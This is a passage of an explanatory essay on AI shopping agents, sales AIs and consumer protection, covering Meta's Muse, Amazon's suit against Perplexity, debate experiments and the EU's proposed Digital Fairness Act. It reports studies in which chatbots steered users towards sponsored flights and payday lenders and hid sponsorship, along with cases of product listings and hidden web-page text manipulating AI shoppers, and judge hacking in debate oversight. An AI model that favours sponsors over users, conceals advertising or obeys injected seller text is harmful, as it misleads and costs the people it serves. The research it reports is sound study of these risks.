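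Even a user's AI that argues well may come from a supplier that earns money from sellers, and sellers may block it or learn how to influence it.

### Errands, refunds and cheaper bills

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) describes Muse as an app that can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for people without technical skills. Adults can use it for free or pay $20 or $100 a month. According to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Meta Muse, the AI Agent*, the paid plans allow more use but add no features, so paying probably doesn't get a user a better negotiator.

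Each user's agent runs on its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud. According to Clubic, a second agent, called Sentinel, checks every action before it reaches the internet, and Muse pays with a single-use card. Asianet Newsable's *META Launches Personal AI Assistant Designed To Handle Everyday Tasks* adds that Muse asks the user to approve each purchase. That would be a good moment to raise objections, but a request for approval only protects the user from an agent that spends without permission. It doesn't tell her that a $200 warranty is overpriced.

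Smaller companies offer similar help. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* describes Wajo's agent Fo, which returns online purchases, traces lost luggage and negotiates medical bills. One user got $250 back from returns she wouldn't otherwise have bothered to make. When a website blocks Fo, or an institution has no website, a human assistant can finish the job. Another agent, Instinct, searches its user's bank transactions for forgotten or duplicate subscriptions and cancels them. It was still in private testing when Clubic wrote about it.

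A general assistant can haggle too. Clubic reports that AJ Stuyvenberg, an engineer, had ChatGPT renegotiate his internet contract with Verizon. After a little over an hour of live chat with customer service, Verizon had cut the price from $94.99 to $69.99 a month and added a $47.50 credit, saving him $347.50 over the year.

Comcast had already offered Stuyvenberg a faster connection for $50 a month. Switching would have saved him about $190 more in the first year, if the offer had no other costs. He may have had good reasons to stay. An AI whose task is to lower the Verizon bill has no reason to ask about them, but an advocate arguing against the contract would have asked about them first.

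The same problem could arise with the washing-machine warranty. If an agent bargains the price down from $200 to $150, the customer still pays $90 more than the warranty returns on average. The discount might make her more willing to buy it.

An agent that cancels forgotten subscriptions comes closer to being a counter-advocate, because it identifies spending the user doesn't need. But it finds the subscription after she has started paying, when the seller is no longer trying to persuade her.

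For now, the easiest way to get a counter-advocate is to paste the warranty terms into a general assistant and ask for the case against buying. Researchers turned ordinary models into debaters largely by giving them instructions, and a shopper can do the same. She doesn't need to share any passwords. In a survey of 1,500 American consumers cited by International Business Times Australia, 58% said they would not share passwords with any AI agent, and only 8% would trust Meta with them. However, she has to realise that she needs a second opinion and trust the assistant that gives it.

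### Assistants that also work for advertisers

Some assistants earn money from the companies whose products they discuss. By 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were using people's chat histories to choose advertisements, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the ChatGPT advertisements were reportedly earning revenue at an annual rate of about $100 million.

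*Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, has promised to keep Muse conversations out of that business. That promise limits what Meta does with the user's information, but Meta still has reason to favour a seller. It expects most people to use the free version, and PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* points out that this leaves the $100 plan and merchant commissions to cover the cost of running Muse. A company that earns a commission on each sale loses a commission whenever its agent talks a user out of buying.

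In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested how models behave when the company that runs a chatbot and the person using it want different things. They gave 23 models the role of assistant on a flight-booking site. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see, encouraged each model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much.

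Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored flight anyway. When they did, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights. The AI bookseller in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* likewise relied much more on slanted descriptions than on false ones.

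The most troubling test involved payday loans, which are short-term loans with very high interest rates. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt encouraged the model to promote well-known payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model that recognised the loans as harmful could therefore leave them out without disobeying. Nine of the ten models tested suggested the lenders more than 60% of the time, while the tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, did so at most 1% of the time.

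But Claude Opus 4.5 was also among the worst at disclosing sponsorship. When it mentioned a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, it almost never identified the airline as a sponsor. A user who trusted it because of the loan result could still have received advertising without knowing it.

The experiment shows that a company could get most of these models to favour sponsors with a mild hint and no special training. It doesn't show that ChatGPT or any other real assistant slants its answers towards advertisers, because Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves, and a company might keep its advertising separate from the model's answers. The flights also differed mainly in price, whereas a real traveller might pay more for a better schedule.

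Maier and colleagues repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them open. The open models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time and mentioned payday lenders in 95.8% of their replies to the user in financial trouble. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mentioned them in all 200 of their replies. These counts may be too high because the researchers searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also appear in a warning against such loans. They read 30 replies and concluded that fewer than 2% were miscounted, but 30 is too few to establish such a low rate.

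The researchers also ran 1,200 trials with GPT-3.5 in which they varied the site's commission and the user's wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points. The model recommended the sponsored ticket as long as the user could afford it, almost regardless of how much the company would earn. A customer who tells an assistant that she can easily pay for a warranty might therefore get worse advice.

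### What a user can do with one sentence

Maier and colleagues then tested whether the user could undo the bias. They added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the company's instructions in place.

| Request added by the user | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
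| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

(The figures show how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.)

Asking the model to be independent worked least well, and telling it how to choose worked much better. The user's request also reduced sponsored recommendations more than a change to the company's instructions did. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate of sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table reduced the rate to zero.

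The most successful request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight was never the cheapest, so the size of the effect is less surprising. Choosing a warranty is harder because buying none is always cheapest, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often the machine breaks down. A table helps only if the assistant can fill in the breakdown rate.

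The researchers tested these requests on flights but not on payday loans. They doubt that teaching people to compare products would protect someone in financial distress, who cannot shop around. They see safety training of the models as the only protection available in that case.

### A duty of loyalty

A lawyer owes her client a duty of loyalty, so she must put the client's interests before her own and may not secretly take money from the other side. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and Stanford University are working to apply the same principle to AI agents in a project called Loyal Agents. The "agent advocates" that Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar proposed rest on a similar idea.

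A company could try to meet such a duty by instructing its model to serve the user. When Wu and colleagues tested this, it worked only for some models. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to consider only the customer. Other models improved but kept some of their bias. A legal duty would therefore need to cover an agent's behavior in tests as well as its instructions. Wu and colleagues argue that each company should have to prove that its own chatbot puts users first, because models differ so much that one company's good results are weak evidence about another's.

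Existing law covers part of the problem. In the United States, the FTC considers it deceptive to present a ranking as objective when payments have influenced it. Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, told The Indian Express that rules against lying, hiding a product's flaws and leaving advertisements unlabelled would carry over well to chatbots. He also suggested limiting when a chatbot may advertise during a conversation. Enforcement would be difficult because a chatbot writes a different advertisement each time and may begin it in the middle of a sentence.

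Labels alone would not make an agent loyal, and they did little to protect people in the bookshop experiment. A duty of loyalty would go further by forbidding the agent from steering the user towards the sponsor.

Deciding what loyalty requires could be hard when users differ. Recommending a $1,300 flight over a similar one at $600 harms a rich traveller less than a poor one, but it is still bad advice. Liu worries that people will pretend to be poor to get better deals from chatbots. A loyal agent may also still argue badly, because the duty removes its reasons to side with the retailer but doesn't give it the retailer's repair records or training data.

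### Sellers that refuse to deal with agents

An agent can't compare prices or place orders on a site that blocks it. CBS News names Amazon, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase among the companies that have banned agents from carrying out transactions for consumers.

Amazon blocked Meta's AI agent, Muse, on September 21, 2026. Amazon told the Los Angeles Times that it had neither authorised the agent nor known about it in advance, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details without identifying itself as an AI. An Amazon spokesperson said such services should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Meta said in its launch announcement that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods.

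Security is a reasonable concern, since an agent with access to an account can spend the customer's money. But sellers also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Neale Mahoney, an economist at Stanford, told CBS News that companies block agents because agents make it harder to increase revenue. Many companies profit when customers don't claim refunds or forget to cancel. Clubic cites Business Insider's calculation that insurers would lose $2.8 billion a year in premiums if 5% of Americans with car and home insurance used an AI agent and paid 10% less as a result.

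Other companies have welcomed Muse. Shopify, which runs online shops for many retailers, arranged for the agent to check out at all of them. PYMNTS also lists PayPal, Stripe and Ticketmaster among the companies that allow it. These firms make money when a transaction goes through, so they benefit from an agent that buys things. Fewer companies might work with an agent that argued against purchases.

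People may not shop through an AI agent even if sellers are willing to deal with it. OpenAI has closed Instant Checkout, an earlier shopping service, and PYMNTS takes this as a sign that signing up merchants doesn't persuade customers to use an agent.

Companies can also use their own AI agents to deal with customers' agents. Bouygues Telecom, a French phone company, announced in December 2025 that it was introducing AI agents with access to its billing and customer records. It expects to automate half of its exchanges with customers within three years. A customer's agent asking for a discount could then be dealing with an AI that can look up how long she has been a customer and what she pays.

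### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has also gone to court, suing the AI search company Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause this kind of shopping, and that Perplexity later resumed it by disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon objects to agents because they "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

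In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that prohibits deliberately accessing a computer without permission and obtaining information from it.

The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on August 4. It reasoned that Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses the site. The court therefore found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking law. The Indian Express reports that this was the first federal appeals decision on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

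Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On September 10, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to have the agent banned. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's August opinion that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

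The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon has amended its lawsuit. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might succeed (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). That claim would presumably avoid the appeals court's objection, because the company's employees, not its users, would have accessed Amazon's site. On December 1, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's iPhone and iPad assistant go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

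The August ruling makes it harder to use an anti-hacking law against a user's agent, at least in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, but it doesn't require a retailer to serve one. Amazon blocked Muse eleven days after losing in September.

A counter-advocate needs less access than a shopping agent. It has to read the warranty terms, but it doesn't have to log in or pay. If the retailer blocks it, the customer can paste the terms and the sales AI's claims into the counter-advocate in another window. But that takes effort at every step, and many people won't bother for a product they are about to buy anyway.

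### Selling to the shopper's AI

An agent that gets into the shop has to read what the seller has written. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much a single sentence in a product listing can influence an AI shopper. They tested pairs of headphones and coffee machines in four steps:

1. They matched two products on price, customer rating and specifications.
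2. They added a sentence, such as a claim that the product was a bestseller, to one of the descriptions.
3. They asked a model which product it would recommend to a customer.
4. They raised the price of the product with the added sentence until the model chose it only half the time.

They call the extra price at that point the sentence's price-equivalent. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product when it costs g percent more than the other, then

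price-equivalent = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ 1/2.

| Sentence in the headphone listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less |
| Bestseller with over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| Number one bestseller with over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% |
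| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." | 22.3% | 7.6% |

For GPT-4o, a claim that a $130 pair of headphones had 10,000 customers offset about $17 of extra cost. If warranties worked the same way, a retailer could charge about $26 more for a $200 "bestselling" plan than for an otherwise identical plan before GPT-4o switched to the cheaper one.

Some of this influence may be reasonable, since a product with many buyers could be better and the models treated the claims as information. The result for the last sentence in the table is a clearer sign of a flaw. The competing product's listing stated the same fact negatively, saying that 1 in 10 buyers returned it, yet GPT-4o accepted a price 22.3% higher for the product with the positive wording.

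The models did not fall for every sales tactic. GPT-4o almost ignored audio experts' recommendation of a coffee machine. Claude Sonnet avoided products that were nearly out of stock, although such warnings often attract people. Its other figures are low partly because it responds strongly to price. When the products cost the same, it still preferred the one that experts recommended. At the other extreme, Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products at more than twice the price of the alternative.

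A platform can influence an agent without writing anything if it chooses which product to show first. GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3% of the time overall and about 65% of the time when the added sentences had little effect. Buecheler and colleagues corrected for this by showing each product first in half of the trials, but a retailer would have no reason to do the same.

Sellers can also search for the sentences that work best. The researchers scored nine sentences on GPT-4o and retested the strongest. Its price-equivalent was 13.3 percentage points higher than the average of the nine. A retailer could run such a test on popular models without involving customers. The researchers also cite a more aggressive method from earlier work, in which specially written web pages made real search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'.

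A sales claim may mislead a customer more easily when it comes from her own AI. She expects the retailer to call its warranty a bestseller, so she may discount the claim. If her agent recommends the warranty because of the same claim, she hears the retailer's argument from a source she believes is on her side.

The experiment was deliberately simple, so it can't be used to predict how often this will happen in real shops. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and each category had only six pairs of products. Each model had to answer with one word, "Left" or "Right", without searching for reviews or asking what the customer wanted. The researchers also did not tell the models to disregard claims they could not check. A shopper could give her agent that instruction in one sentence, just as she could ask for a comparison table, but the experiment did not test whether the instruction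 works.

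## Which rules could make up for a weaker advocate?

A shopper can give her AI better instructions but can't control the retailer's. Regulators could limit the retailer's AI, make the retailer release information, or change how customers reach a decision. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies by having people judge debates in which the stronger advocate argues for the wrong answer. The evidence comes from debates between equally matched advocates, experiments with a single persuader, and calculation.

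### The same AI on both sides

A parity rule could require the retailer to use a model that customers can also get, or to spend no more on each conversation than the counter-advocate does. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a stronger debater can be expected to win even when the situation favours the weaker one. The paper suggests modelling such a contest as two debaters that run the same program with different amounts of computation.

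A limit on computation could make a large difference. In the rating formula, the 77% win rate that Khan and colleagues measured for the best of 16 drafts against a single draft corresponds to a gap of

400 × log₁₀(0.77 / 0.23) ≈ 210 points.

That is just past the break-even gap of 200 points in the worked example.

Requiring both sides to have equal models and budgets would leave the other sources of the gap in place. The retailer could still post-train its copy of the model on past sales, and it would still have the repair records. Enforcing the rule would also require an inspector who could examine the retailer's model, training and instructions. The European Union (EU) may give officials some of this power through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis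 by the Irish law firm William Fry, courts and authorities could order companies to disclose evidence of how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. But a retailer could change its AI many times before a case reached that stage.

An inspector could instead test the AI from outside by sending people to pose as customers and recording what they end up believing. This would detect an advantage from any source, including post-training. The retailer's best way to evade the test would be to recognise these people and give them a milder AI.

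Word limits are the easiest kind of parity to check, because anyone can count words. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, AI lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to keep to their speed and message length. But a retailer could get around a limit on its chat by moving claims to the product page.

Parity also has a downside for customers. In the worked example, the sales AI's 400-point lead raised the share of customers who accepted a good offer from 76% to 97%. A rule that weakened the sales AI would remove that benefit along with the harm.

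### Evidence the customer can check

A different approach is to tell customers to give weight only to claims they can check, and to require retailers to release the data needed to check them. Unlike parity, this addresses the information gap.

Liu and colleagues invited the participants in their detective-story debates to explain their verdicts. People who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often. The sample was small and some stories were harder than others, so this is only a hint. It is still relevant to unequal advocates because the researchers had rewritten some speeches to exploit the reader's biases.

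Releasing the data doesn't guarantee that the counter-advocate will use it well. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater could have used the story's evidence better in 46% of the debates where judges chose the wrong answer. Those debaters were skilled people, and a weak AI given thousands of repair records might also miss the important ones.

Regulators could address this by requiring sellers to disclose one specific figure, such as the average amount paid out per warranty sold. For the $200 warranty that figure is $60, and a customer who sees both numbers can judge the offer with little help from an advocate.

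Retailers would have to collect and publish the data, which would be harder for small shops. The rule also has a loophole, since a washing machine that came out this year has no five-year record. If the manufacturer changed the model number every year, no machine on sale would have one, so the rule would have to require retailers to publish the record of the closest earlier model. A retailer might also switch to claims that nobody can check, such as the "peace of mind" a warranty brings, and customers would have to ignore those.

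EU law already comes close to requiring sellers to release data. The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the existing ban on misleading omissions. As Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, a seller may not leave out, hide or delay material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if doing so is likely to change that decision. A customer could argue that a warranty's average payout is material. But the ban is weaker than a rule that specifically requires sellers to disclose the average payout, because she would have to win the argument after buying the warranty.

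### Extra turns and the first word

Rules could make up for a weaker counter-advocate by giving it more turns or the last word. The best evidence for extra turns comes from Kenton and colleagues, who found that a rebuttal partly made up for a weaker judge but did not test whether it makes up for a weaker advocate.

Extra turns won't help if the judge can't follow what the weaker side says. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) examined 24 debates in which an AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve concerned logic problems. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error of its own, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. The other 12 concerned general questions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater persuaded the judge to accept a convenient reading. People may follow an argument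 better than a 2024 model, but a customer can also miss a point her advocate has made.

Showing the counter-advocate's opening statement next to the sales pitch, or before it, might help more than giving the counter-advocate the last word. In Liu and colleagues' debates, people did better when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first.

The customer also has to keep reading. Michael and colleagues found that judges often ended debates too early, sometimes right after changing their minds. A shop could disable the "buy" button until the counter-advocate has replied once. This would delay everyone, including customers with a good offer, and many people would probably learn to click past the reply.

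Some ordinary debating rules would widen the gap. The AI debaters in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) argued under the rule that a side concedes any argument it doesn't answer. In the 2026 experiments, an unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Under that rule, a counter-advocate that could answer only 12 of them would concede the other 25 or so.

### The burden of proof

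Customers can reverse that rule by ignoring any claim the retailer doesn't prove. This addresses both the information gap and the difference in skill, because persuasive writing can't make up for a missing repair record. In the earlier example based on Shin's work, a customer who refused every unproven offer was right 95% of the time, even though her own advocate rarely found proof.

Results with AI judges suggest that such a rule would target the more common mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviewed 20 sets of verdicts, and in 14 of them at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong solutions. With the weakest models, however, the judge's errors were split about evenly between accepting wrong solutions and rejecting correct ones, and made-up objections accounted for 45% of the critic's errors. A customer with a weak counter-advocate should therefore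 demand evidence for its objections too.

Some courts have long favoured one side deliberately. *When Consensus Acquits* describes the rules in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law. A court needed a majority of two to convict but only one to acquit, the defence spoke first, and a judge could change his vote to acquit but not to convict. In disputes over money, a majority of one was enough for either side.

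The difference reflects how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. Wrongly buying the $200 warranty costs the customer $140 on average, while wrongly refusing it at $40 costs her $20, so she has good reason to make the retailer prove its case.

She can adopt this rule without any change in the law, and she loses only the good offers that the retailer can't or won't prove are good. The retailer can most easily get around the rule by presenting something that looks like proof, such as real statistics about a different machine.

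### Time to cancel

A cooling-off period lets a customer cancel after the sales AI has stopped talking to her. In the EU, this right of withdrawal lasts 14 days and requires no reason, according to the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from BEUC, the European consumers' organisation. A cooling-off period protects her whatever the source of the seller's advantage, as long as she reconsiders.

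The persuasion experiments described earlier did not test a real cooling-off period. The closest comparison is the bookshop experiment, in which about one in seven of the people who had kept their book gave it up after the researchers revealed the sponsorship. If misled warranty buyers cancelled at the same rate, the combined loss of 100 customers with a 400-point gap would fall from $10,640 to $9,120. Even that may be optimistic, because nobody will tell most buyers that the AI misled them.

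Fourteen days may also be too short for the persuasion to fade. In the US election experiment, about a third of the AI's effect remained after a month. If it faded at a steady rate, about 60% would have remained after two weeks:

(1/3)^(14/30) ≈ 0.60.

In the British policy experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. By the same calculation, 84% to 92% of the effect would have remained after two weeks. Persuasion may fade faster at first, which would make these percentages too high.

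A counter-advocate could make the cooling-off period more useful by checking the warranty after the sale and reminding the customer before the deadline. The customer would no longer have to decide while the retailer's AI was talking to her. The retailer could respond by making cancellation difficult or by offering a gift that she loses if she cancels. Voters have no cooling-off period.

### Asking several judges

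A persuader can learn which mistakes a judge tends to make. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors. If a judge always trusts technical language, for example, a debater can steer the argument towards technical points. Random errors are less useful to a debater, who can't predict them. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury of different kinds of judges could reduce the danger, since a trick that works on one may fail on another. They also warn that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same bias.

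Carro and colleagues tested some of this with panels of AI judges, again using equally matched debaters. They instructed about half of the judges to start with a false belief. In seven-member panels drawn from a pool of five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model did slightly worse after discussion, and their members gave in to the majority too easily. Members who were right but in the minority changed their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those who were wrong and in the minority.

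Unequal advocates create a further problem, which we can see by extending the worked example. With a 400-point gap, each judge has a 24% chance of recognising a bad offer. If three judges decide independently and the majority wins, the chance that they are right is

0.24² × (3 − 2 × 0.24) ≈ 15%.

The jury does worse than one person because each member is more likely to be wrong than right. It does better than one person if every member must approve the purchase.

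| Who decides | Right when the seller is right | Right when the seller is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 97% | 24% | 60% |
| Majority of three | over 99% | 15% | 57% |
| All three must approve | 91% | 56% | 74% |
| Majority of seven | over 99% | 6% | 53% |
| All seven must approve | 80% | 85% | 83% |

Seven judges who must all agree would do better than a single judge who hears two equal advocates and is right 76% of the time. But these figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. If the sales pitch always fooled the same kind of person, and all seven judges were of that kind, the jury would be no better than one judge.

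AI judges tend to share mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges, and its best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. But the AI jury in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. A jury that disagrees that often would block many good purchases if every member had to approve.

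Few people would assemble a jury to decide whether to buy a warranty. A customer could ask assistants from several companies, which takes little time or money, or ask friends, which takes longer and means telling them about her finances. Juries are better suited to a consumer organisation that evaluates one sales pitch on behalf of thousands of customers. The retailer could make that harder by having its AI give each customer a different pitch.

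### Discounting the stronger side

A customer who knows that the retailer's AI is stronger can give less weight to its victories. If the seller's AI wins a debate, the odds that its claim is true become

odds before the debate × (chance it wins when right / chance it wins when wrong).

With a 400-point gap, the seller's AI wins 97% of debates when it is right and 76% when it is wrong, so a win multiplies the odds that it is right by only about 1.28. If the two sides were equally likely to be right beforehand, the seller's claim is 56% likely to be true after its AI wins. A win for the counter-advocate is much stronger evidence and makes its claim 89% likely to be true, but it happens in only about one debate in seven.

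| | Equal advocates | Seller 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's claim starts at 50% and its AI wins | 76% | 56% |
| Seller's claim starts at 30% and its AI wins | 58% | 35% |

Suppose that only 30% of offers like this are good. With a 400-point gap between the advocates, a customer who always sided with the winner would be right 46% of the time. If she discounted properly for the gap, she would refuse the offer whoever won and be right 70% of the time, but the debate wouldn't affect her decision. With equal advocates, she could side with the winner and be right 76% of the time. Discounting protects her from the stronger AI but doesn't replace the information that a fair debate would have given her.

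The price matters as well as the odds. Suppose the retailer's AI claims that 45% of machines need a $500 repair, and the counter-advocate argues for 12%. If the retailer is right, the $200 warranty is worth $225 and the customer gains $25 by buying it. If the counter-advocate is right, she loses $140. At 56%, the average result of buying is

0.56 × $25 − 0.44 × $140 = −$47.60.

She should therefore refuse, even though the retailer's claim is probably true, because the warranty is worth buying only if the claim is at least 85% likely.

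The main difficulty is that she has to know how large the gap is. The people with the weaker agent in Project Deal gave little sign of noticing their disadvantage, and no experiment cited here tested whether people can discount correctly. An independent body could publish ratings for sales AIs, but it would have to use human judges, because a model's rating with AI judges may not carry over to people. Even then, a retailer could submit a weak version for testing and use a stronger one in the shop.

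She could also rely on her own confidence. In a study by Carro and colleagues, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were correct 75.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judgments. Only 28% of judgments met that threshold. The debaters were equally matched, though, and a much stronger persuader might make people confident in the wrong answer.

### What the EU's proposal covers

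The Digital Fairness Act would regulate AI agents that buy things for consumers. It was still a draft in December 2026, when techUK's *The Digital Fairness Act* summarised it for British technology companies. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can still change it. If they pass it, its rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force.

Article 26 covers companies that offer consumers software agents that can make contracts for them. Each user would choose whether to approve every purchase, only certain purchases, or none. If the agent's supplier receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the supplier would have to disclose this and get the user's approval, even if she had chosen to let the agent buy without it. CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in a Czech trade magazine,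 reports that the legal scholar Christoph Busch thinks this should stop agents from becoming "double agents". It also reports that the law firm Bristows finds it unclear whether the rule covers a commission that the supplier receives only after a sale.

These rules address an agent's loyalty, so an honest agent that is much weaker than the retailer's could comply with all of them. Article 27 deals directly with contracts between a buyer's AI and a seller's AI, but it mainly relaxes the paperwork, for instance by letting the seller provide information in machine-readable form. Neither William Fry nor CIOtrends describes any requirement that the two AIs be comparable in ability.

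Article 26 may not cover a counter-advocate. The definition requires software that can make decisions with legal effects for the user, such as entering a contract, and a counter-advocate only gives the user arguments. A supplier that took money from retailers to soften those arguments might then be subject only to the general rules on unfair practices. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it might not apply if the law treats the warranty as insurance.

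The proposal would not require shops to admit a customer's agent. William Fry also points out that the ban on manipulative interfaces does not mention sellers who manipulate the agent itself, for example with hidden instructions on a product page.

That ban, in Article 10, could limit the retailer's AI more directly. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, and that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations. Authorities would have to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation. The AI bookseller would be a difficult case because it mostly told the truth and steered people by describing some books with less enthusiasm.

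DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer organisation, had wanted the law to go further by changing the rules on the burden of proof and taking account of "digital asymmetry" when defining vulnerable consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the draft's definition of vulnerable consumers refers to disability, age, credulity, and misfortunes or circumstances serious enough to impair a person's judgment. Having a worse AI than the shop's does not obviously qualify. The proposal also covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it would not help a voter whose AI is weaker than a campaign's.
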